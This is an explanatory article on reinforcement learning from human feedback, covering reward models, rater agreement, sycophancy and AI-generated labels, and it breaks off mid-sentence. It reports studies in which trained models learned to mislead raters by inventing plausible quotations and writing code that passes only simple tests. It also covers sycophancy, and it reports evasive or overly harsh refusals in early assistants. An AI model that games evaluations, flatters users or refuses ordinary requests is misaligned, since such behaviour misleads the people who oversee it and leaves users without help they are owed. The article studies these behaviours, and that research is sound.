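# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what human raters are still needed for when models score and critique each other

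## What did human raters contribute to RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This gives it grammar, facts and a fair amount of skill, but continuing a web page is a different task from helping someone with a question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it continued with invented questions and answers about the flavour of the awakened mind.

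In RLHF, a company pays people, called raters, to look at several answers to the same request and say which is best. It then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. Companies also call raters annotators, labellers or AI tutors. Researchers developed the method around 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and moved on to text a couple of years later. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's ideas back to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

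RLHF is now one of several training stages. In mathematics or programming, a program can often check the final answer and assign a reward without a human rater. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

### The procedure on one example

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle half an hour to the beach. The model has to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

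Training starts with demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote. Here the demonstration is the man's own short summary of his post. The researchers had about 123,000 posts with such summaries, and they trained the model to reproduce the summaries, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The result is the starting policy, where "policy" means the language model in training.

The next step is to sample answers, in this case two summaries of the post. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. Summary B mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and his question about what to bring. In the paper, A came from a model that had already gone through RLHF, but the two summaries still illustrate what a rater sees. Suppose the rater picks A because B leaves out that this is his first date. The post, the two summaries and the label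 "A is better" form a preference pair.

One such label is of little use on its own, since the policy will go on to write many thousands of summaries that no rater ever reads. So the researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. They take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

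$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Say the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the reward model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 77%. Training then minimises the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

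The rater chose A, so the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26, and training moves the two scores a little further apart. Had the rater chosen B, the loss would have been about 1.46, and training would have pushed the scores the other way more than three times as hard. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither loss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, state formally that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself, which is why Stiennon's team shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

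No rater takes part in the last step. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Without a check, this process tends to find the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

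$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π_ref the fine-tuned model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the policy has become 100 times more likely than the original model to write summary A, the penalty is 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23, which reduces A's score from 1.5 to 1.27. If the reward model mistakenly gives 2.0 to near-gibberish that the policy has become 10¹⁸ times more likely than the original to produce, the penalty is about 2.07, which is more than the reward.

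*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the need for a separate reward model without changing the rater's job. The penalised objective has an exact best policy for any given reward, so the equation can be rearranged to give the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, so the preference pairs can train the policy directly.

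Even in classic RLHF, human raters judge only a small share of the outputs. Their comparisons train a reward model, which does most of the judging. Stiennon's team released 64,832 human comparisons, while the reward model scored a million summaries in each of their main training runs. Later methods changed where the reward model's training data came from.

Human raters contributed a small part of the training, but it improved the results a lot. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large with only supervised training, the figure was 43%.

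### Who the early raters were

The summarisation project hired raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and through two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had picked and why. The project kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The rater then compared the summaries, using a nine-point scale to show how confident they were in their preference. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, in roughly descending order of importance, but gave no hard rules for trading one against another, which raters were expected to learn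 through practice.

Stiennon's team supervised its raters this closely because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters thought were good but its researchers thought were fairly poor. The team said it wanted raters to apply the researchers' own standard of quality, and that it hired them because the researchers could not make all the comparisons themselves.

Two years later OpenAI applied the same procedure to whatever its customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They screened candidates on four things:

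- whether they flagged the same passages as sensitive as the researchers did;
- whether they ranked answers as the researchers did;
- how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts;
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

The cutoffs were soft, at around 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine, law or programming. The general instruction to raters was to skip items that needed expertise they lacked.

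The contractors' work went into two datasets. One held about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and contractors had written most of these prompts themselves. The other held about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, for which contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement-learning stage used a further 31,000 customer prompts, which had no human labels. After training, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

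The instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and said what to do when these conflicted. While labelling training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice or loan applications. For borderline cases, the rule of thumb was to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. OpenAI published the full document and later deleted it; Lambert recovered a copy.

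Instructions of this kind can affect how the finished model behaves. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed several. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their own guidance, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. In their account, raters rewarded hedging, the reward model learned to score it highly, and the policy learned to hedge. If that is right, the raters were faithfully passing on the researchers' rule. The paper describes the model as aligned to the preferences of its contractors and of the researchers who instructed them.

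By contrast, for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It recruited US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and others on Upwork. By the time the researchers vetted the workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read the workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, guessing that people who write well and ask interesting things also judge well. They did not filter anyone on agreement.

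Raters chatted with the model, choosing between two candidate replies at each turn and continuing from the one they chose. For the helpfulness data, about 118,000 comparisons, they chose the better reply. For about 44,000 others, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the worse reply. Choosing the worse reply kept moving the conversations in a harmful direction, and the researchers came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have raters mostly pick the better reply.

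The Anthropic researchers expected human feedback to have the biggest advantage where people's intuitions are rich and easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules or automate, so they looked for tasks that were as familiar as possible. Stiennon's team similarly used only sections of Reddit that the general population could understand. Because both teams picked work that suited their raters, their success is weak evidence about how untrained raters would do on harder material.

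### How a company buys preferences

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times Anthropic's total. Candidates took four tests, covering grammar, reading and writing, handling of sensitive topics, and agreement with the Meta team's preferences. They had to match those preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Once hired, a rater wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different variants of the model, and marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better.

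Meta used those degrees of preference to set a margin, larger for clearer preferences, and subtracted it from the score difference inside the loss. With the earlier scores of 1.5 and 0.3, a margin of 1 raises the loss on the pair from 0.26 to 0.60, so training pushes the scores further apart than it would if raters had recorded only which response was better.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because each round of training changes how the policy writes, and a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it has seen. Before each new round, Meta gathered fresh comparisons on the newest version of the model, and it went through five successive RLHF versions. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the preference data cost about $8 million, correcting a first guess of $20 million.

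Most buyers spend less. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter in the 2026 text of the textbook, describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The buyer first has to find a vendor, and vendors have a limited supply of raters and favour buyers with big budgets and well-known names. The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities. Buyers have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

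The first weeks are for calibration. Raters misread the instructions, the buyer discovers the instructions were wrong, and Lambert expects much of the first batches to be thrown away. By week four or five, the buyer hopes to see the model improve. If the training pipeline isn't ready by then, batches keep arriving with labels on answers from a model nobody has much confidence in. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model, which he calls the cost of doing business.

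Many new teams avoid all this by skipping human data and using a model's labels or somebody else's reward model. Part of the appeal of replacing raters is that a model needs no contract or six-week ramp-up, regardless of how well it judges or what each label costs.

### Kinds of rater and kinds of work

The raters in all four projects were generalists, meaning they were hired without a test of expertise in the subject they judged. They can fairly be called "unskilled" only in this sense, which doesn't imply a lack of education. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree. Specialist raters, such as physicians who mark medical answers or programmers who review code, are hired for their tested knowledge of a field, language or craft. The same person can be either, depending on the task, so a physician counts as a generalist when comparing two limericks.

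Raters also do several different jobs, and "human feedback" covers all of them.

| Job | What the rater hands over | Main use | Early case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | The better of two answers, or a ranking of several | Training the reward model | Stiennon and colleagues: 64,832 comparisons |
| Scoring | A number or a yes/no flag for one answer | Evaluation and record-keeping | Ouyang and colleagues: quality from 1 to 7, plus flags such as "gives harmful advice" |
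| Correcting | An edited answer | Cleaning up demonstrations | *Llama 2*: reviewers fixed small faults and rejected the rest |
| Writing | A prompt, or an answer worth imitating | Supervised fine-tuning | *Llama 2*: 27,540 examples |
| Attacking | A conversation that draws out a harmful reply | Safety training and testing | Anthropic: about 44,000 comparisons |

Models have taken over some of these jobs faster than others. They began to rival people early at writing ordinary demonstrations. Meta's researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that their fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those their annotators had written, so they shifted effort from writing answers to comparing them. *Llama 2* explains why this should work. Annotators' writing varies in quality, and a model that imitates it also learns from the worst examples. Imitation also limits the model to the level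 of the best writer on the team, whereas raters can recognise answers that are better than any they could write themselves.

That argument holds only while the rater can tell which answer is better. Almost anyone can judge a summary of a stranger's beach plans, but spotting the flaw in a long proof or in an answer about a drug interaction may take as much knowledge as writing the answer.

Attacking models gets harder as they improve. Over several rounds of testing and retraining one of Meta's smaller models, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45, and by then Meta was using experts for this work. Lambert reports that, apart from preferences, companies now mainly want to buy prompts and challenging tasks at the edge of what models can do. Developers of the newest models have not made public how they divide preference labelling between people and machines.

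## How reliable are the judgements of raters without special training?

Two people who compare the same pair of model answers disagree roughly a quarter to a third of the time. This was true in the projects that established RLHF, and the rate is similar in most later datasets. The effect of this disagreement depends on the mistakes behind it, because some average out over thousands of labels and others carry over into the trained model.

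### How often raters agree

OpenAI's first project to train summarisers on preferences did poorly on this measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with raters from the labelling firm Scale 46% of the time on summaries and 38% of the time on a task about sentiment. Guessing would have given 25%. Stiennon and colleagues, who supervised their raters much more closely, got about 73% on summaries. But their raters chose between only two summaries, so guessing would already have given 50%. A fairer comparison asks how far each figure lies between guessing and perfect agreement:

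$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from guessing. By this measure, agreement was 28% for summaries in the 2019 project and 46% in Stiennon's. The improvement is real but smaller than it looks from the raw percentages.

*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, had four raters judge each pair. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used university students as raters. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, had people check a sample of pairs and let them declare a tie.

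| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers, on the same set of summaries as the row above | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors with each other | 77.3% |
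| Anthropic's 2022 project | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| *HREF* | Each rater with the others | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Students with each other | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness |
| *TaP* | Raters with each other | nearly 80% |

The researchers who wrote Stiennon's instructions agreed with one another no more often than with their raters, so much of the disagreement must come from the comparisons themselves. On the hardest pairs, two summaries sampled from the same model, the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that many disagreements are oversights or different readings of the instructions, which discussion can settle, although people also give way to each other when they discuss.

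Estimating raters' accuracy from their rate of agreement requires further assumptions. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72% then implies that each rater is right about 83% of the time.

How often raters agree is not a reliable measure of how well they judge. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, but both will be wrong whenever the longer answer is worse. Two readers with different tastes in poetry can disagree without either making a mistake, and Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open questions about preference data. The contractors whom OpenAI hired without a screening test agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did,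 but this probably doesn't mean that they judged better.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose five raters judge an answer independently, and each is right 65% of the time. Their majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.65^{k}\,0.35^{5-k} = 0.336+0.312+0.116 \approx 0.76$$

So a majority vote among five mediocre raters is about as reliable as one fairly good rater. Suppose instead that the answer is misleading, perhaps because it is wrong but confidently worded, and this cuts each rater's chance of being right to 45%. The same formula gives 0.276 + 0.113 + 0.018, or about 41%, so the vote is less reliable than a single rater. Adding more raters makes it even less reliable. With 101 raters, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, although it is almost always right in the 65% case.

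Even on ordinary material, majority votes fall a little short of what independent raters would achieve. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, but three independent raters at 72% should have reached 81%. Shared mistakes among the raters would explain the gap, but so would mistakes by the researchers, since one wrong label from a researcher can make all three raters look wrong.

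Training a reward model pools labels from many similar pairs, so it has a similar effect to holding a vote on each pair, which most projects don't do. Suppose careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If raters click the wrong button one time in ten, A wins 74% of the labels and the difference shrinks to 1.05, but A still scores higher. If instead a shared bias lowers A's share to 45%, the difference becomes −0.20, and reinforcement learning will train the policy to write more answers like B.

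This helps explain why Stiennon's team usually collected one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. Discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not help. Random mistakes do little harm if there are enough labels, but mistakes that raters share need a different remedy.

### What raters tend to favour

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what raters reward when they give only an overall score. One group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less.

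The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, and themselves checked 300 answers for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answers sounded authoritative. Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may just sound more confident.

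These raters were paying attention. As a check, the researchers included some answers to a different question, and raters scored them lower more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked these answers as less factual, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make its facts less true. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other ratings, and an ordinary attention check would not catch that.

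An answer's length and appearance can have similar effects. Hosking and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The earlier study attributed this to a wordy, chatty style. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The researchers had told raters that lying isn't helpful but hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking.

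Researchers have paid most attention to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Even the most influential feature changed an answer's probability of winning by only about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, and truthfulness also helped.

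In a more direct test, researchers showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to users who held one of 266 common misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong. The other agreed with the user, and the researchers had picked it from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconception and could not look anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

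More recent work suggests that the pull towards agreement is weaker than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In three sets of human preferences, they had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public website where visitors compare two models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

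The datasets differ most where agreeing with the user would be a mistake. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Sycophancy therefore seems to vary with who the raters are and what the project asks them to do, rather than being a fixed habit of untrained raters. Even data that rewards agreement for good reasons carries some risk, because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a model may learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

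### Wrong answers that look right

A weakness that raters share matters more once a model is trained on their judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, raters saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 raters were native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run the code. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

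The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the raters' habit of writing a couple of simple tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that raters approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

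| Task and reward | Time limit | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first reading experiment, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Adding more votes could well have raised the error rate further, as in the 45% example.

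Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. Laziness therefore doesn't explain their mistakes. The difference was in the answers. After RLHF, the reading model was better at inventing plausible quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed all the raters' simple tests but failed harder ones.

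Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what caused this. They found what they consider major bugs in the training code, which cut the stories to 482 tokens before the model saw them, so in most cases the model could not have known the right answer. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna's team fixed these problems for the Chatbot Arena version, using a newer model with room for the whole story, training made the answers more accurate. The original team replied that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward models on purpose to imitate raters with no time to check it.

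The critics' argument is stronger, at least on the reading task. A model that can't see the evidence has little to learn except persuasion, so the study gives only weak support to the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But Chandna's team did not repeat the part of the study with human raters, and their objections do not apply to it. Those raters could read the passage and had a financial incentive to judge correctly, yet they approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to persuade.

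GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives an idea of how well people do with more than three minutes. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, where guessing gives 25%. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. The questions are hard by design, so the results are weak evidence of how well raters judge answers to the average chatbot request. Still, someone who can't find the right answer among four options in half an hour is unlikely to spot the flaw in a well-argued wrong answer.

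Few studies have directly tested how accurately generalists judge the newest models' answers, and the closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of labelling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had crowd workers and language models sort texts into categories taken from 14 research papers, then measured their agreement with human coders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models averaged 0.329 and crowd workers 0.199, and the models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Both scores are low, and sorting texts is not the same as choosing the better answer, but companies once gave this kind of work to crowds by default.

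### Raters who use models themselves

Some people hired for their human judgement use a chatbot to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated language model use at around 30% among workers on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. Asking workers not to use a model, and showing the abstract they had to summarise as an image to prevent copying, cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of the 31 workers identified by the most reliable signs, only 11 admitted using a model. The summaries that looked machine-written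 kept more of the key terms than the others (40% against 31%) but were more alike. Banning models may therefore make summaries worse, but buyers who want to know what people think still have to try to keep models out.

Later figures depend heavily on the method. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) flagged 8% of Prolific participants in a five-minute survey for copying its text and pasting in text from elsewhere. This check misses anyone using a browser extension. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written responses from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written responses, and the share was 60% among people with more than five years' experience. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used models for open-ended questions.

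All of these figures are for writing tasks, so they may not apply to preference labels. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a rater saves less work by asking a chatbot, and the company has no pasted text to look for. When raters do consult a model, the company pays human prices for a model's opinion, and any study that checks models against these "human" labels is partly comparing models with models.

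### What better instructions, time and pay can fix

Many of these poor results come from people working quickly, alone and for little money, so a defender of generalist raters can fairly blame the pay and working conditions. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of output, ran a chat room and office hours, and showed raters where they had disagreed with others. In spot checks, Anthropic found that the general Mechanical Turk workforce produced considerably lower-quality work than US workers with the platform's "master" qualification. Hosking and colleagues think that training raters and giving them an incentive to be accurate could at least partly correct the biases they found.

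Unreliable raters can also make cheap labels expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number of examples from local students cost $68.75. The students were right 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English, though the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

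Screening raters only for carelessness has a limited effect on reliability. The raters for *HREF* had to get at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right to qualify, but they still agreed only 67% of the time on the real ones. Raters in Wen's study also made mistakes despite bonuses and practice examples.

Extra time can help raters a lot when everything they need is on the page. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people who read the passages with no time limit, so careful readers could settle questions that others got wrong when they had only three minutes. On GPQA, half an hour with web access barely helped, because the questions required knowledge that people couldn't pick up in that time. A buyer can therefore reasonably pay generalists to read a long document more slowly, but a graduate-level chemistry answer needs a chemist, or at least a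 way to point a generalist to the flaw, such as a written critique.

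## How can a model supply the preference labels, and does it train as good a model?

A critique can help a rater choose between two answers, but a language model can also make the choice itself. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rest of RLHF stays the same. As Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, RLAIF learns the probability that the labelling model prefers one answer over the other, instead of the probability that a person does. How well this works depends on how much the two probabilities differ and how the differences affect training.

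### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful answers. Anthropic's previous assistant often dodged sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Correcting this through RLHF would have meant collecting new labels, typically tens of thousands. A short list of written principles is quicker to change, and people can read it to see what the model is supposed to do.

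The method starts with a model that has been through RLHF for helpfulness only, so it will help with almost anything. In the first stage, this model rewrites its own bad answers:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app.
2. They ask it to say how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
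3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. It now advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. They repeat the critique and the revision until they have four revisions per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

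The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The second stage produces preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, usually one that has had only pretraining, receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers use the probabilities that this model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as its next words as the label. They train a reward model on 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness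 comparisons, then run reinforcement learning as usual.

The researchers also tried letting the labelling model reason before it answered. This improved its accuracy on test questions, but the model had usually settled on one answer by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the team limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a score difference of log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, while a label of 60% corresponds to only 0.41. The limited label still records which answer was preferred, but the reward model no longer learns to give the two answers very different scores.

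The only human job that disappeared from training was comparing answers for harm. Researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples in the labelling prompts. For the fine-tuning and the comparisons, crowdworkers had written all of the helpfulness prompts and 42,496 of the harmful ones, and a model generated the other 140,335 harmful prompts. Crowdworkers had also made every helpfulness comparison. A model wrote nearly a million further prompts for the reinforcement learning. The model that critiqued itself had already been trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

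Crowdworkers who talked with both models judged the Constitutional AI model more harmless than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human labels came from raters following older instructions that probably favoured evasive answers. For the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. New human labels collected under these instructions might have worked as well as the model's, but they would have taken longer and cost more, which was part of the reason for using a model.

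Too much training against the model's labels made the policy overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

Anthropic still uses a constitution for its Claude models, but according to Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, its methods have changed substantially since this paper.

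### How a model labels one pair

Bai's team changed the instructions, the prompts and the labeller at once. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the labels. They took pairs that human raters had already judged, including the Reddit summaries from Stiennon's project, and had them judged again by Google's PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three model sizes they used.

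The prompt begins with instructions. For summaries, these define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would. The researchers may add worked examples. They then give the model the post and the two summaries and ask it to explain which summary is better. They add its explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token.

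Those probabilities depend partly on which summary comes first, an effect called position bias. When the researchers swapped the order, PaLM 2 L chose the same position again for 18% of pairs, which means it preferred a different summary each time. In nearly all of these cases it chose whichever came first. PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version, chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Some prompts, such as one in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), include an instruction to ignore the order, but the model may still be influenced by it. Lee's team asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

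Take the two summaries of the post about the first date, where A mentions that it is his first date and B leaves this out. Suppose the model gives these log-probabilities:

| Order | Log-probability of "1" | Log-probability of "2" | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.86 |
| B first | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.43 |

The last column rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the first row, that is

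$$\frac{e^{-0.2}}{e^{-0.2}+e^{-2.0}} = \frac{0.819}{0.819+0.135} \approx 0.86$$

The model prefers whichever summary comes first, so asking only once would make the winner depend on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 0.64 for A. If coming first adds the same amount in both orders (here about 0.22), averaging removes the bias completely. A model that always chose the first summary with certainty would average 0.5, which carries no information about the summaries.

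The researchers keep the 0.64 as a "soft label" instead of rounding it up to a win for A. The reward model's loss becomes

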